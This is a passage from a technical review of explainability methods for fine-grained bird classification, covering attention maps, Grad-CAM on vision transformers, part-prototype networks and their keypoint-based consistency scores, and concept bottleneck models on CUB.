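Kibria and Lafond (2026), in *Assessing Representation Semantics Under Language Pretraining in Fine-Grained Classification*, used both kinds of test to compare two ViT-B/16 models that started from the same ImageNet weights. They trained one to name the species in CUB photographs and the other to help a mostly frozen language model, GPT-2, write the photographs' captions. They then trained both on species labels for five more rounds with identical settings. The final accuracies were similar, at 85.7% for the label-trained model and 84.7% for the caption-trained one. They used their own split of the dataset, so these figures aren't directly comparable with scores on the standard split.

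They made two maps for every test photograph, one with ordinary rollout and one with a gradient-weighted version. The gradient-weighted version was inspired by Chefer and colleagues' method but is considerably simpler. It gives each head a single weight, the average gradient over its whole attention table, and continues rollout from the weighted sum.

The maps were scored on five measures. The first two are areas under masking curves, with masked patches replaced by the median colour of the training photographs. The third is the share of the map that falls on the background. The fourth, keypoint emphasis, divides the average brightness in circles around the visible parts by the average brightness on the rest of the bird, so a map that is equally bright in both areas scores 1. The fifth, the earth mover's distance, is the smallest total of weight times distance moved that would turn the map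 into blurred spots centred on the keypoints. Unlike the other two measures that use annotations, it penalises weight that narrowly misses a keypoint less than weight that lands far away.

| Measure | Rollout, label-trained | Rollout, caption-trained | Gradient-weighted, label-trained | Gradient-weighted, caption-trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Area, most important masked first (lower is better) | 0.120 | 0.090 | 0.176 | 0.133 |
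| Area, least important masked first (higher is better) | 0.782 | 0.714 | 0.772 | 0.705 |
| Share on background (lower is better) | 0.612 | 0.564 | 0.685 | 0.614 |
| Keypoint emphasis (higher is better) | 1.102 | 1.113 | 1.134 | 1.225 |
| Earth mover's distance (lower is better) | 0.142 | 0.133 | 0.148 | 0.144 |

The caption-trained model did better on four of the five measures with both kinds of map. Kibria and Lafond conclude that training on captions made it rely more on the bird and its parts, which accuracy doesn't reveal. The differences were in the same direction with a larger transformer, ViT-L/16, and on photographs of cats and dogs, where only the masking and background measures were available.

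The evidence for better localisation is reasonable, but the effects are mostly small. With rollout, keypoint emphasis rose by only 0.011. The background figures are also less impressive when compared with a uniformly bright map, which would score the share of the picture that is background. That share is probably around 0.7, because the bird's box fills about half of a typical CUB picture and the bird fills only part of the box. The label-trained model's gradient-weighted map scored 0.685, so it may be hardly better than a uniform one.

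The claim about faithfulness is weaker. The caption-trained model lost confidence faster when the most important patches were masked first, but also when the least important ones were, as one would expect if it simply copes less well with masked pictures. Su and Luo's measure, the difference between the two areas, partly corrects for this and reverses the result. With rollout, the difference is 0.662 for the label-trained model and 0.624 for the caption-trained one. With gradient weighting, it is 0.595 and 0.572. The result also reverses for the larger transformer. The caption-trained model stays ahead on the cats and dogs, so the claim may have some truth, but the bird results don't establish it.

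Crediting the captions has two further problems. The label-trained model had two stages of species training and the caption-trained one had only the second, so some of the differences may come from less training on labels. Also, many of the p-values are below 10⁻³⁰⁰ because they were calculated by treating 8,646 pairs of maps as separate observations, even though the maps come from only three training runs of each kind. The p-values show that the average differences between these particular models are real, but they are much weaker evidence of what another training run would produce.

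### Maps that ignore the classifier

A heat map should change if the model loses what it has learned. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer et al., 2018) tested this by replacing a network's learned weights with random ones, layer by layer from the output backwards, and checking whether the maps changed. A method that works like an edge detector can keep outlining the bird neatly after the network has stopped recognising birds.

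Raw attention and rollout fail the first step of the randomisation test because neither formula contains the final matrix, which turns the class token into 200 scores. Filling that matrix with random numbers would reduce accuracy to about 0.5% but leave every map unchanged. Randomising earlier layers would change the maps, since it changes the attention. Jeanneret and colleagues' maps do use the final matrix, and in their test the correlation with the original map fell below 0.5 as soon as they randomised that matrix.

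Stability can also be misleading, because a map that never changed would be perfectly stable but explain nothing. Nishankar and colleagues added slight noise to photographs and measured how much each map changed. On the ViT-B/16, rollout was the most stable of the 13 methods, scoring 0.09 against 1.94 for Grad-CAM (lower is more stable). But its maps were nearly flat, and their highest point fell inside the object's box 64% of the time, compared with 61% for a random point.

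This seems to conflict with Kibria and Lafond's results, in which rollout had better masking scores than the gradient-weighted maps. But the two studies used different photographs and measures. The pointing game scores only the highest point, so one misplaced bright patch can make a map fail even if its ranking of the other 195 is useful.

Darcet and colleagues, as summarised by Zimmermann and colleagues, found that some transformer tokens in uninformative areas, such as plain background, grow unusually large and appear as bright spots in attention maps. The network apparently uses these positions to store information about the whole image. A bright patch of empty sky may therefore accurately show where the class token attended, but give a viewer the false impression that the sky mattered.

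To remove the artefacts, Darcet and colleagues added a few extra tokens, called registers, that provide storage not tied to any patch. In Zimmermann and colleagues' model, switching to a version of DINOv2 with registers raised the share of the map on the bird from 73.5% to 95.0%, and accuracy on CUB from 83.3% to 88.3%. This model's maps show patch features rather than attention, so the artefacts evidently affect more than one kind of heat map.

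### More than a hundred versions of Grad-CAM

Grad-CAM came from convolutional networks, whose layers consist of feature maps: grids that show where the network detected some pattern. For each feature map A^k, it averages the gradient of the class score over the grid to get a weight α_k, and then computes

map = ReLU(Σ_k α_k A^k),

where ReLU sets negative values to zero. A ViT has no feature maps of this kind. Someone applying the method has to choose a layer, a place within that layer (the tokens before attention, the attention table or the output of the small network, for example), and whether to take the gradients from the class token or the patches.

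In *Grad-CAM for Vision Transformers*, Wall, Wang and colleagues (2026) counted well over 100 plausible combinations for a single ViT-B/16 and drew the maps that many of them produce for one photograph of a terrier. Some maps highlighted the dog, while others highlighted its surroundings or looked almost like a negative of the expected picture. Many last-layer maps were nearly blank because the classifier discards the patch tokens after that layer, so changing them has no effect on the score.

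They then read 175 papers that used Grad-CAM or a closely related method on transformers. Only 26 justified their version or stated which earlier adaptation they followed, and these 26 used 13 distinct methods. Another 101 cited only methods designed for convolutional networks, and 17 cited only a software library. The audit covered two sets of conference proceedings and one journal, so the proportions may differ elsewhere.

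In 135 of the papers, Grad-CAM served only as an illustration. Vagueness about which version was used does limited damage there, although researchers who can choose from a hundred maps may well print the one that looks best. It matters more when Grad-CAM is the baseline for a new method. Wall and colleagues note that Chefer and colleagues used a baseline version they described as the best they had found, which is honest but doesn't show how another version would have done. In their own work, Nishankar and colleagues found that Grad-CAM's instability score on the ViT-B/16 was 1.94 with a standard library and 0.27 with their minimal implementation.

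Their comparison also suggests that a method's performance on convolutional networks poorly predicts its performance on transformers. They ranked the methods on each of the eight networks by pointing game score, and the average correlation between pairs of rankings was 0.35. Grad-CAM++, a refinement of Grad-CAM, scored 0.97 on a convolutional network but only 0.49 on the ViT-B/16, where picking a random point would have scored higher.

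### The case for attention maps

Defenders of attention maps point out that the weights are part of the computation. *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* (2026) argues that rollout stays closer to how a transformer moves information than gradient methods do, because it is computed from the attention matrices the network used to produce its answer. On this view, it is acceptable for rollout to ignore the class as long as one treats the map as a record of where the class token gathered information.

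The best-known objection comes from work on language models. As Mondal and Jagtap (2026) recount in *In Transformer We Trust?*, Jain and Wallace found that they could replace a trained model's attention weights with very different ones and get almost the same prediction. If two conflicting maps can lead to the same prediction, neither seems to be the reason for it. One reply is that the model used only one of the two sets of weights, and that it could have used the other doesn't show that the first went unused. This is fair, but it defends the map only as a record of the weights the model used. *Class Activation Mapping in Explainable Computer Vision* (2026) repeats a more basic objection that the reply doesn't answer, which is that a token can receive a lot of attention without mattering to the predicted class.

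Mondal and Jagtap observe that people still use attention widely for debugging, where the standard of proof is lower. Someone who sees a classifier's attention fall on the water behind a jaeger has a reason to paint out the water and run the model again. If the answer changes, the map has helped find a real fault. This check takes a few seconds, whereas masking every region in turn took Nishankar and colleagues 11 seconds per photograph.

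## Part prototypes and the keypoint scores that rank them

A part-prototype network marks a place in the photograph, as an attention map does, and also shows a training patch with similar features. A user can check these comparisons by eye, one bird at a time. Researchers can also use CUB's keypoints to count how often a prototype stays on the same part of the bird, and they now rank these networks partly by those counts.

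### How ProtoPNet reaches an answer

*This Looks Like That* (Chen, Li et al., 2018) introduced ProtoPNet, the first part-prototype network. It starts from an ordinary convolutional network pretrained on ImageNet. Chen and colleagues crop each photograph to the bird's bounding box and resize it to 224 by 224 pixels. The convolutional layers turn the resized image into a grid of 7 by 7 cells, each holding a feature vector z of 128 to 512 numbers.

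The model also stores ten prototypes for every species, 2,000 in all. Each prototype is a vector p of the same length as z. The model compares every prototype with every cell and converts the squared distance into a similarity:

s(z, p) = log( (‖z − p‖² + 1) / (‖z − p‖² + ε) ).

The tiny constant ε keeps the result finite when the two vectors are identical. For each prototype, the model keeps only the highest of the 49 similarities. It then multiplies the 2,000 maxima by learned weights and adds them up, so the score of species c is

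Σ_j w_cj · max over cells of s(z, p_j).

A photograph of a clay-coloured sparrow had a similarity of 3.95 to a prototype of that species' head and 1.45 to a prototype of a Brewer's sparrow's head. In the formula, these similarities correspond to squared distances of about 0.02 and 0.31. If each prototype has a weight of 1 for its own species and 0 for the other, the head adds 3.95 to the clay-coloured sparrow's score and 1.45 to the Brewer's sparrow's.

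In the first of three training stages, Chen and colleagues train the convolutional layers and the prototypes together, with the last-layer weights fixed at 1 for a prototype's own species and −0.5 for all others. The loss adds two terms to the usual penalty for wrong answers. One pulls at least one cell of each training photograph towards a prototype of the right species, and the other pushes the cells away from the prototypes of other species.

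The second stage replaces each prototype with the nearest cell vector from any training photograph of the same species. This step, called projection, makes a prototype visible, because the stored vector now equals the features at a known place in a known photograph. The third stage retrains only the last layer and shrinks the negative weights towards zero, so the model relies less on reasoning such as "this bird is a sparrow because it doesn't look like a wren".

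To show the user a region, the software enlarges the 7 by 7 similarity map to the size of the photograph and draws the smallest rectangle that contains the 5% of pixels with the highest similarity. In a 224 by 224 photograph, 5% is about 2,500 pixels, so the rectangle always covers at least the area of a 50 by 50 square. Its size therefore depends largely on this rule and may have little to do with how much of the photograph affected the match.

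ProtoPNet's accuracy on cropped CUB photographs ranged from 76.1% to 80.2% across six backbones. It was at most 3.5 percentage points below that of the same backbone without prototypes, and on two backbones it was higher. Adding up the scores of three ProtoPNets raised accuracy to 84.8%.

Chen and colleagues used examples to show that their prototypes were interpretable, and did not try to measure how interpretable they were. The training and test patches nearest to one prototype were all heads of black-footed albatrosses, and those nearest to another were all yellow wing stripes of golden-winged warblers. They wrote that a prototype's nearest patches generally showed the same feature, apart from some background prototypes that they could remove.

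### Prototypes for transformers

ProtoPNet only makes sense if the vector in a cell describes the picture at that cell. That assumption is risky for a vision transformer, because its patch tokens exchange information in every layer. In *ProtoPFormer*, Xue, Huang and colleagues (2022) tried the obvious adaptation of removing the class token and feeding the patch tokens into ProtoPNet's prototype layer. The high similarities were scattered over the picture, and many fell on the background. They call this "prototype distraction" and attribute it to attention.

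Their own model, ProtoPFormer, compares ten global prototypes per species with the class token and ten local ones with the patch tokens, then takes a weighted sum of the two sets of species scores. To keep the local prototypes on the bird, it computes attention rollout up to the second-to-last layer and selects the 81 of 196 patches with the highest values. It excludes the other patches from the last layer's attention and from the prototype comparison.

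A training penalty then tidies the maps. It summarises each local prototype's similarity map by a centre μ and a covariance matrix Σ, as if the map were a two-dimensional bell curve. For two prototypes i and j of one species, the penalty on closeness is

max(2 − ‖μ_i − μ_j‖², 0),

so it applies when the centres are less than about 1.4 patches apart. A second term penalises a map whose spread, as measured by Σ, exceeds a threshold.

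Both techniques control where the high similarities fall. But the remaining tokens, like the patches that TransFG selects, already contain information from other parts of the image, so a compact similarity map on the bird's head could be as unfaithful as a scattered one.

ProtoViT, another transformer version, lets a prototype cover several patches. *Birds look like cars* (Baniecki and Biecek, 2025) describes each prototype as a set of up to four token vectors. For a new photograph, a greedy procedure finds the patch tokens that best match these vectors, and the model adds the cosine similarities of the matched pairs. With four pairs, the sum can range from −4 to 4. ProtoViT keeps ProtoPNet's projection step, so each stored set comes from a training photograph.

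Zhu, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Image Classification via Non-parametric Part Prototype Learning*, address a different fault they observed, that several prototypes of one species often land on the same part. A user may then see three comparisons of the wing and none of the head or tail. They find the prototypes by clustering instead of gradient descent. They take the features of a frozen DINO or DINOv2 transformer, discard the background patches and sort the remaining patches of each species into K groups of roughly equal size. The algorithm assigns each patch to exactly one group and looks for the assignment with the greatest total similarity. Each prototype is the running average of its group.

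In a second stage, Zhu and colleagues freeze the prototypes, insert a new transformer block and train it to separate the species. An extra penalty keeps each patch closer to its assigned prototype than to the species' other prototypes. Each species' score is a weighted average of its own K maximum similarities, so a prototype affects only its own species' score.

Without the constraints on the groups, accuracy on CUB was 9.3%, compared with 91.0% for the full model. Clustering without removing the background gave 64.3%. With the constraints and background removal but no second stage, accuracy was 78.0%, which suggests that the frozen features separate bird parts fairly well.

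A prototype that averages many patches may not equal any one of them, so the training patch that a user sees is only the prototype's nearest neighbour. This shows the prototype less directly than in ProtoPNet, whose projection step sets each prototype equal to the embedding of a training patch.

### Consistency, stability and distinctiveness

Huang, Xue and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluation and Improvement of Interpretability for Self-Explainable Part-Prototype Networks*, used CUB's keypoints to test whether each prototype represents a single part. For each prototype, they enlarged its similarity map to the size of the photograph and centred a box of 72 by 72 pixels on the map's highest point. The box covers about a tenth of a 224 by 224 pixel photograph. They then recorded which of the 15 keypoints fell inside the box as a list o(x) of 15 zeros and ones.

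The consistency score is the percentage of prototypes that count as consistent. For each prototype, o(x) is averaged over all test photographs of the prototype's own species, and the prototype counts as consistent if the largest of the 15 averages is at least 0.8.

Here is a made-up example with ten test photographs of one species (most species in CUB have about 29).

| Photographs | Keypoints inside the prototype's box |
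|---|---|
| 1 to 5 | Beak, forehead, crown, left eye |
| 6 and 7 | Forehead, crown, nape, right eye |
| 8 | Crown, nape |
| 9 | Throat, breast |
| 10 | None, because the peak is on a branch |

The crown is in the box in eight of the ten photographs, so its average is 0.8. The forehead gets 0.7, the beak and left eye 0.5 each, the nape 0.3, the right eye 0.2, and the throat and breast 0.1 each. The largest average just reaches the threshold, so this prototype is consistent. If the box had missed the crown in photograph 8, the largest average would have been 0.7 and the prototype would not have counted as consistent.

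Like the fixed-radius test, this one can't distinguish neighbouring parts of the head, so a prototype that passes as a crown detector might be matching the forehead.

The threshold is also harder to reach for some parts than for others. CUB marks the left and right wings separately, and the published formula treats them as different parts. A prototype that always lands on the nearer wing, left in five photographs and right in the other five, scores only 0.5 for each. It misses the threshold unless the box also contains a keypoint common to both views, such as the back, often enough. Prototypes on the head reach the threshold more easily because seven keypoints lie close together there.

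For the stability score, Huang and colleagues add random noise with a standard deviation of 0.2 to each photograph and compute o(x) again. A photograph is stable if the whole list is unchanged, and the score is the share of stable photographs, averaged over prototypes. Photograph 1 is unstable if the box shifts by a few pixels and no longer contains the beak, even though the peak is still on the head. Photograph 10 is stable wherever the peak lands on the empty background. A prototype that always matched the branch would therefore have perfect stability and zero consistency.

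Zhu and colleagues added distinctiveness, which measures whether the prototypes of one species highlight different places. In each test photograph, they draw a box around the peak of each of the true species' K prototypes. In their main comparison, the box size is a quarter of the image size. For every pair of boxes, they compute the intersection over union (IoU), which is the shared area divided by the total area the two boxes cover. Distinctiveness is 1 minus the average IoU over all pairs and test photographs. If two of three boxes coincide and the third does not overlap them, the IoUs are 1, 0 and 0, and the photograph scores 0.67.

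This calculation doesn't use any annotations, so prototypes scattered over the background would also score well. Zhu and colleagues recognise this and report a fourth measure, comprehensiveness, which is the IoU between the bird's outline and the combined area that the prototypes strongly highlight.

### Low scores and their relation to accuracy

Huang and colleagues tested ProtoPNet on five convolutional backbones and found consistency scores between 15.1% and 31.6% and stability scores between 53.8% and 60.4%. On every backbone, more than two thirds of the prototypes failed the consistency test. The albatross-head prototypes were evidently better than the typical prototype.

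Huang and colleagues blame two features of the design. First, the deep layers of a network may not preserve spatial information. To correct this, they measure how similar the features are at every pair of locations in a deep layer, do the same for the corresponding locations in an early layer, and penalise differences between the two sets of similarities. Second, ProtoPNet allows a prototype to lower the scores of other species. If a Chipping Sparrow prototype matches the wing, training discourages it from matching the nearly identical wing of a Field Sparrow, which pushes it away from a part that the two species share. They therefore let each prototype count only towards its own species.

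With a ResNet-34 backbone, their complete model reached 70.6% consistency, 72.1% stability and 84.0% accuracy, compared with 15.1%, 53.8% and 79.2% for ProtoPNet. But much of the gain in consistency came from less prominent changes they made to ProtoPNet before adding either remedy: a different similarity function, new training settings and a penalty that pushes a species' prototypes to be at right angles to one another. These changes alone raised consistency to 52.9%. Restricting prototypes to their own species raised it to 67.5%, and aligning the layers added the last 3.1 points.

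Huang and colleagues also report that, on each backbone, the more accurate prototype networks generally had higher consistency and stability scores. ProtoPNet was more accurate on species with a larger share of consistent prototypes, and its consistency rose during training. They argue that accuracy should rise with both scores because a model that compares the head in one photograph with the stomach in another will make mistakes.

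This is reasonable, but better features and more training improve both, which could also explain much of the pattern. Other comparisons in the same paper fit the pattern less well. ProtoPNet was most consistent on VGG-19 and ResNet-152, the two backbones on which it was least accurate. Adding up the scores of five ProtoTrees, which arrange their prototypes in a decision tree, raised accuracy from 82.2% for one tree to 87.2%, but consistency stayed at about 17% because combining the trees did not improve their prototypes.

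The results on transformers are a stronger counterexample. Zhu and colleagues retrained several older methods on self-supervised transformers, using their official code. The table gives the results for a DINOv2 ViT-B backbone with five prototypes per species. Deformable ProtoPNet splits a prototype into pieces that can move relative to each other, ProtoPool lets species share prototypes, and TesNet keeps a species' prototypes at right angles to one another. EvalProtoPNet is Zhu and colleagues' name for the model from Huang and colleagues.

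| Method | Consistency | Stability | Distinctiveness | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoPNet | 1.3% | 63.8% | 12.0% | 88.2% |
| Deformable ProtoPNet | 2.8% | 80.4% | 10.3% | 88.1% |
| ProtoPool | 29.3% | 57.5% | 89.6% | 89.9% |
| TesNet | 58.6% | 74.6% | 81.9% | 90.4% |
| EvalProtoPNet | 67.8% | 74.4% | 72.1% | 90.1% |
| Non-parametric prototypes | 66.4% | 83.0% | 94.5% | 90.8% |

ProtoPNet classified 88.2% of the birds correctly with almost no consistent prototypes, compared with 87.1% for Huang and colleagues' best single convolutional model. A strong backbone can evidently support an accurate classifier whose prototypes don't correspond to parts.

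The background loophole also seems to explain why the first two methods have low consistency but fairly high stability. In Zhu and colleagues' example pictures for ProtoPNet, most of the strongly highlighted areas are outside the bird. If a peak stays in the sky, the list of keypoints doesn't change, which would keep stability high.

In this table, the non-parametric prototypes score highest on stability, distinctiveness and accuracy, though their lead over Deformable ProtoPNet on stability is narrow. EvalProtoPNet scores slightly higher on consistency. Distinctiveness depends heavily on the number of prototypes, so a ranking at one setting may not hold at another. With three prototypes per species instead of five, EvalProtoPNet scored 25.7% on distinctiveness and TesNet scored 41.2%. Methods designed for convolutional networks may also have needed more tuning to suit a transformer.

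### A fixed set of prototypes

*OPAL* (Carretero, Angulo and colleagues, 2026) removes the learned prototype vectors. It gives a convolutional network 1,000 output channels, five for each species in CUB. At every location, a softmax across the channels makes their values add up to 1, so a high value in one channel leaves less for the rest. The model takes each channel's maximum over the picture and rescales the resulting vector of 1,000 numbers to length 1. Each species has a fixed target vector, with equal values in its own five channels and zeros elsewhere, and the model predicts the species whose target is nearest.

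OPAL requires no projection step and no special penalties in training. It shows the user where the predicted species' five channels peaked and where the same channels peaked in other photographs. With a ConvNeXt-Tiny backbone, OPAL reached 85.6% on CUB, compared with 84.2% for the backbone alone. Carretero and colleagues have not adapted it to transformers and say that doing so would require a new way of making tokens compete.

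In Carretero and colleagues' comparison, OPAL had the second-highest consistency, 50.5%, and the second-highest stability, 75.9%. LucidPPN had the highest consistency, 71.2%, but it trains with part masks from a separate model. PIP-Net had the highest stability, 89.7%. It pretrains its prototypes to respond similarly to two altered versions of the same photograph, which is close to what the stability score measures.

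The comparison is less direct than it appears. Its figures for ProtoPNet, ProtoTree and ProtoPool match those Huang and colleagues reported for ResNet-152, a different backbone. It also omits their own model, which scored 62.1% on consistency and 70.8% on stability with ResNet-152. If that model were included, OPAL would rank third on consistency and stay second on stability.

An experiment within OPAL is more informative because the backbone stays the same. Removing both the competition between channels and the maximum over locations lowered accuracy by only 0.6 percentage points, from 85.6% to 85.0%, but lowered consistency by 10.2 points and stability by 10.8. Accuracy is therefore a poor substitute for measuring the prototypes directly, even if accuracy and these scores often improve together.

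### Similarity that people can't see

The keypoint scores measure where a prototype matches, but the explanation "this looks like that" also implies that it matches there because the patches look alike. In *This Looks Like That... Does it?*, Hoffmann, Fanconi and colleagues (2021) argue that ProtoPNet is interpretable only if the network scores two patches as similar exactly when they look similar to a person. They tested convolutional ProtoPNets on CUB and found that the networks could score patches as similar when they look different to a person, and as different when they look similar.

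In the first experiment, they took a correctly classified photograph and a prototype that matched a sensible place, such as the bird's head. They then searched for a small change to the pixels that would lower the similarity at the head and raise it somewhere else. No colour value could change by more than 8 on a scale of 0 to 255. In their examples, the head prototype matched the bird's stomach after the change, often with very high similarity, although the photograph looked the same to a person and the predicted species stayed correct.

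They repeated the search on 200 photographs, using the five most strongly matched prototypes for each. They moved at least one prototype in 99.5% of the photographs with a ResNet-18 backbone and in 93.0% with ResNet-34.

Hoffmann and colleagues accept that this result is not very surprising, since neural networks are generally vulnerable to deliberately designed noise. A defender of ProtoPNet could add that a birdwatcher's camera won't produce such noise. Hoffmann and colleagues also tried the standard defence, training on photographs that already contain the noise. This reduced the attack's success rate to 34.0% and 27.0%, but it also reduced accuracy on clean photographs, from 75.8% to 56.3% with ResNet-18 and from 79.6% to 58.8% with ResNet-34.

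In their second experiment, which needed no attacker, they picked 100 of the 200 species at random and saved those species' photographs as heavily compressed JPEG files. The compression leaves traces that people barely notice, and a similar difference could arise by accident if the photographs of different species came from different sources. They trained a model on the mixture, then compared its prototype matches on compressed and uncompressed versions of the same test photographs. When the traces were absent, the similarity to the best-matching prototype often dropped sharply, and other prototypes took its place.

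The models had relied on the compression. Their accuracy was 80% to 82% when the test photographs had the same pattern of compression as the training set, but 45% to 50% when none had extra compression. Yet the explanation for a compressed photograph would show two similar-looking bird parts, so a user would have no reason to suspect that compression had contributed to the match.

The remedy took less work here. When Hoffmann and colleagues compressed training photographs at random, regardless of species, accuracy was 75% to 78% on both versions of the test set. The similarities also became less erratic, though the problem did not disappear. This works if the developer already knows which irrelevant feature to randomise, but a good explanation should help the developer find that feature.

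Other designers have tried to explain more fully what a match means. *This Looks Like That, Because ... Explaining Prototypes for Interpretable Image Recognition* (2020) adds an explanation to the prototypes that ProtoPNet has learned. Carretero and colleagues describe LucidPPN as an attempt to separate colour from shape. This would help with a match between two wings, where the pictures alone don't show the user which property mattered.

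Transformers have the same problem. Baniecki and Biecek replaced the prototypes of a ProtoViT bird classifier with patches from photographs of cars. After fine-tuning, the classifier still got 85.7% of the test birds right, compared with 87.2% with bird prototypes.

The consistency score could miss such a substitution because it uses only the position of the match in each test photograph, not the training patch shown beside it. A prototype taken from a car door would count as consistent if it still peaked on the same wing in at least 80% of a species' photographs.

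### When the region differs from the evidence

Even the position of a match can mislead. If the picture is divided evenly, each cell in ProtoPNet's 7 by 7 grid corresponds to a square of 32 by 32 pixels. But each convolutional layer combines neighbouring cells from the layer before, so the features in one cell of a deep network can depend on a much larger area. Enlarging the similarity map assumes that the features in each cell still mainly describe the corresponding square. Huang and colleagues point out that the earlier designs don't guarantee this.

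They measured how closely the pattern of similarities between locations in a deep layer matched the pattern in an early layer, where features depend on small areas of the image. On a scale where 100% means identical patterns, ResNet-34 scored 12.4% without their alignment penalty and 70.8% with it. Some improvement was inevitable, since the penalty trains the network to make the patterns agree. The penalty makes deep features more like local ones, but it doesn't prevent a cell from using information outside its square.

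Tan, Zhou and Chen (2024), in *Post-hoc Part-prototype Networks*, identify another mismatch, which comes from taking the maximum similarity. A heat map may colour the head strongly and the wing moderately, but only the highest cell enters the score, so the similarity shown on the wing contributes nothing. The values in the map therefore don't add up to the species' score.

Their remedy starts with a classifier that someone has already trained in the ordinary way. For each species, such a classifier has a weight vector v, and the species' score is the average of x · v over the feature vectors x in the grid. Tan and colleagues split v into k part vectors, so that

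v = p₁ + p₂ + … + p_k, and average(x · v) = average(x · p₁) + … + average(x · p_k).

Each part vector has its own heat map, and the averages of these maps add up exactly to the score. Accuracy doesn't change because the classifier still computes the same thing. With ResNet-34 and three part vectors per species, consistency on CUB was 62.3%, stability 79.5% and accuracy 82.3%.

Tan and colleagues find the part vectors by factorising the features of a species' training photographs into non-negative pieces, a technique that tends to separate objects into recognisable parts. A few such pieces can't reproduce v exactly, so the researchers divide the remainder among the pieces in the way that least changes how the heat maps look.

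On ImageNet, with three pieces per class, adding this remainder raised a ResNet-34's accuracy from 16.4% to 75.1% and a ViT's from 50.8% to 76.3%. Much of the information needed to tell the classes apart therefore comes from what the recognisable parts leave out, even though the heat maps may look like a head, a wing and a belly.

The exact sum also applies only to the feature grid, not to the image's pixels. Tan and colleagues found that the areas of different prototypes were less separable in the ViT, and suggest that the ViT preserves the image's spatial layout less well. Encoding each region on its own would test more directly whether the features come from that region.

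## Concept bottlenecks trained on bird attributes

A concept bottleneck model (CBM) scores named properties of the bird. It might give "black wing" a score of 0.97, which anyone can check against the photograph. A prototype network matches one wing to another and leaves the user to work out what they have in common. Every backbone named in this section is a convolutional network.

### From traits to species

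Koh and colleagues built their CBM from two functions. The function g turns a photograph x into 112 attribute scores, and f turns those scores into a species, so the prediction is f(g(x)). On CUB, g was an Inception-v3 network pretrained on ImageNet and f was a single linear layer. Each species' score is therefore a weighted sum of the 112 attribute scores, so a user can see how much each attribute contributed.

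They compared three ways of training the two functions. Let c be the annotated attributes, y the true species, and L_C and L_Y the penalties for predicting the wrong attributes and the wrong species.

- Independent training chooses g to minimise L_C(g(x), c) and f to minimise L_Y(f(c), y). Here f learns from the annotations and receives predicted attributes only at test time.
- Sequential training chooses g in the same way, then chooses f to minimise L_Y(f(g(x)), y), so f can adapt to g's mistakes.
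- Joint training chooses both at once to minimise L_Y(f(g(x)), y) + λ L_C(g(x), c). A small λ favours getting the species right. Koh and colleagues used 0.01 on CUB.

Only joint training lets the species penalty change the attribute scores.

| Model | Species accuracy | Attribute error |
|---|---|---|
| Independent CBM | 76.0% | 3.4% |
| Sequential CBM | 75.7% | 3.4% |
| Joint CBM | 80.1% | 3.1% |
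| Same network, trained on species only | 82.5% | 9.3% |

The last attribute error comes from a linear classifier trained afterwards to read the attributes from the ordinary network's features.

The joint CBM was only 2.4 percentage points less accurate than the ordinary network. For the average attribute, absent labels outnumber present ones by about nine to one, so a model can get a low attribute error by mostly predicting that attributes are absent. The F1 score, which ignores correct predictions of absence, was 0.92 for the bottleneck models and 0.77 for the ordinary network.

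Koh and colleagues also trained a network to predict the attributes alongside the species, instead of predicting the species from the attributes. This network was the most accurate, at 83.8%, but changing its attribute scores has no effect on the species it predicts.

### Correcting an attribute

The main reason to accept a bottleneck is that a person can correct its attribute scores. If the model gives "black wing" a high score and the wing is brown, the user changes the score and f computes the species again.

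Koh and colleagues simulated this with a program that supplied the right answers. It corrected related attributes together, since a person asked about a wing would name its colour rather than answer yes or no for every possible colour. In the sequential and joint models, f takes raw scores not yet converted to probabilities, and a raw score has no natural value for "yes" or "no". The program therefore used each score's 95th percentile over the training photographs for "yes" and its 5th percentile for "no".

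Corrections raised accuracy substantially for the independent and sequential models. Large gains required several corrections, probably because the program picked groups at random and many were irrelevant to the bird. The independent model gained most, as one would expect, since its f had learned from true attributes. The joint model didn't improve. Feeding its f probabilities instead of raw scores made corrections work, but lowered its accuracy without corrections from 80.1% to 77.6%.

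A real person might achieve much less than the program, which took its answers from a list shared by all birds of a species. Correcting every attribute from that list effectively tells the model the species. In *Residual Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models*, Marcou, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2026) trained a linear classifier on the 112 true values alone, and it identified every species correctly.

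Koh and colleagues limited this by marking the attributes of hidden parts as absent. They also call their results optimistic, because experts make mistakes and birds of the same species vary. Classifiers trained on the crowd workers' answers reached 37.5% accuracy, which suggests that a person answering from the photograph provides much less information than the list does.

### One list for every bird of a species

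Koh and colleagues cleaned up the workers' answers by giving every photograph of a species the same attributes. If workers marked a black wing in more than half of a species' photographs, every photograph of that species is labeled as having a black wing. They then dropped the attributes that fewer than ten species had after this vote, which reduced the 312 attributes to 112. Later work on CBMs has generally used this version of the labels.

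Cleaning the labels was important because CBMs are very sensitive to errors in them. In *An Analysis of Concept Bottleneck Models*, Park, Mun and colleagues (2025) randomly flipped attribute labels before training a CBM with an Inception-v3 backbone. Species accuracy fell from 74.3% with no flips to 50.4% with 20% of the labels flipped and 4.0% with 40% flipped. Average attribute accuracy fell much less, from 96.5% to 91.6% and then 85.4%.

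A minority of attributes accounted for most of the lost accuracy, which the average obscures. About 23% of attributes lost more accuracy than average. With 40% of labels flipped, the model was right about these attributes 39.6% of the time, compared with 98.6% for the rest. For 189 of the 200 species, the five attributes with the most influence on the species' score were all in this vulnerable group.

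Correcting the attributes later repairs only some of this damage. When a program corrected every attribute, accuracy reached 99.8% for the model trained on clean labels but only 53.1% for the one trained with 40% of labels flipped, presumably because its f had learned the wrong weights. With 20% flipped, Park and colleagues raised accuracy to 82.0% by correcting the ten attributes with the least certain scores, compared with 62.1% for ten random attributes.

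Real mistakes aren't random, since a worker is more likely to confuse red with rufous than with blue. These experiments therefore can't show how much accuracy a model would lose by training on the original answers. Saralajew and colleagues measured this by training a CBM with a ResNet-18 backbone on both versions of the labels. Its species accuracy was 72.6% with the species lists and 58.2% with the workers' answers.

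### Looking up the attributes

The cleaned labels create a different problem, which a made-up example with three species and three attributes shows.

| Species | Black wing | Cone-shaped bill | Red breast |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | Yes | Yes | No |
| Q | Yes | No | Yes |
| R | No | Yes | Yes |

Suppose a test photograph shows only the head of a Q, with the rest of the bird hidden behind a leaf. The network recognises the species from the head and outputs yes, no, yes, which matches the list. The linear layer then predicts Q from these answers. To the user, the model seems to have identified the bird by its black wing and red breast, but it inferred those features from the species.

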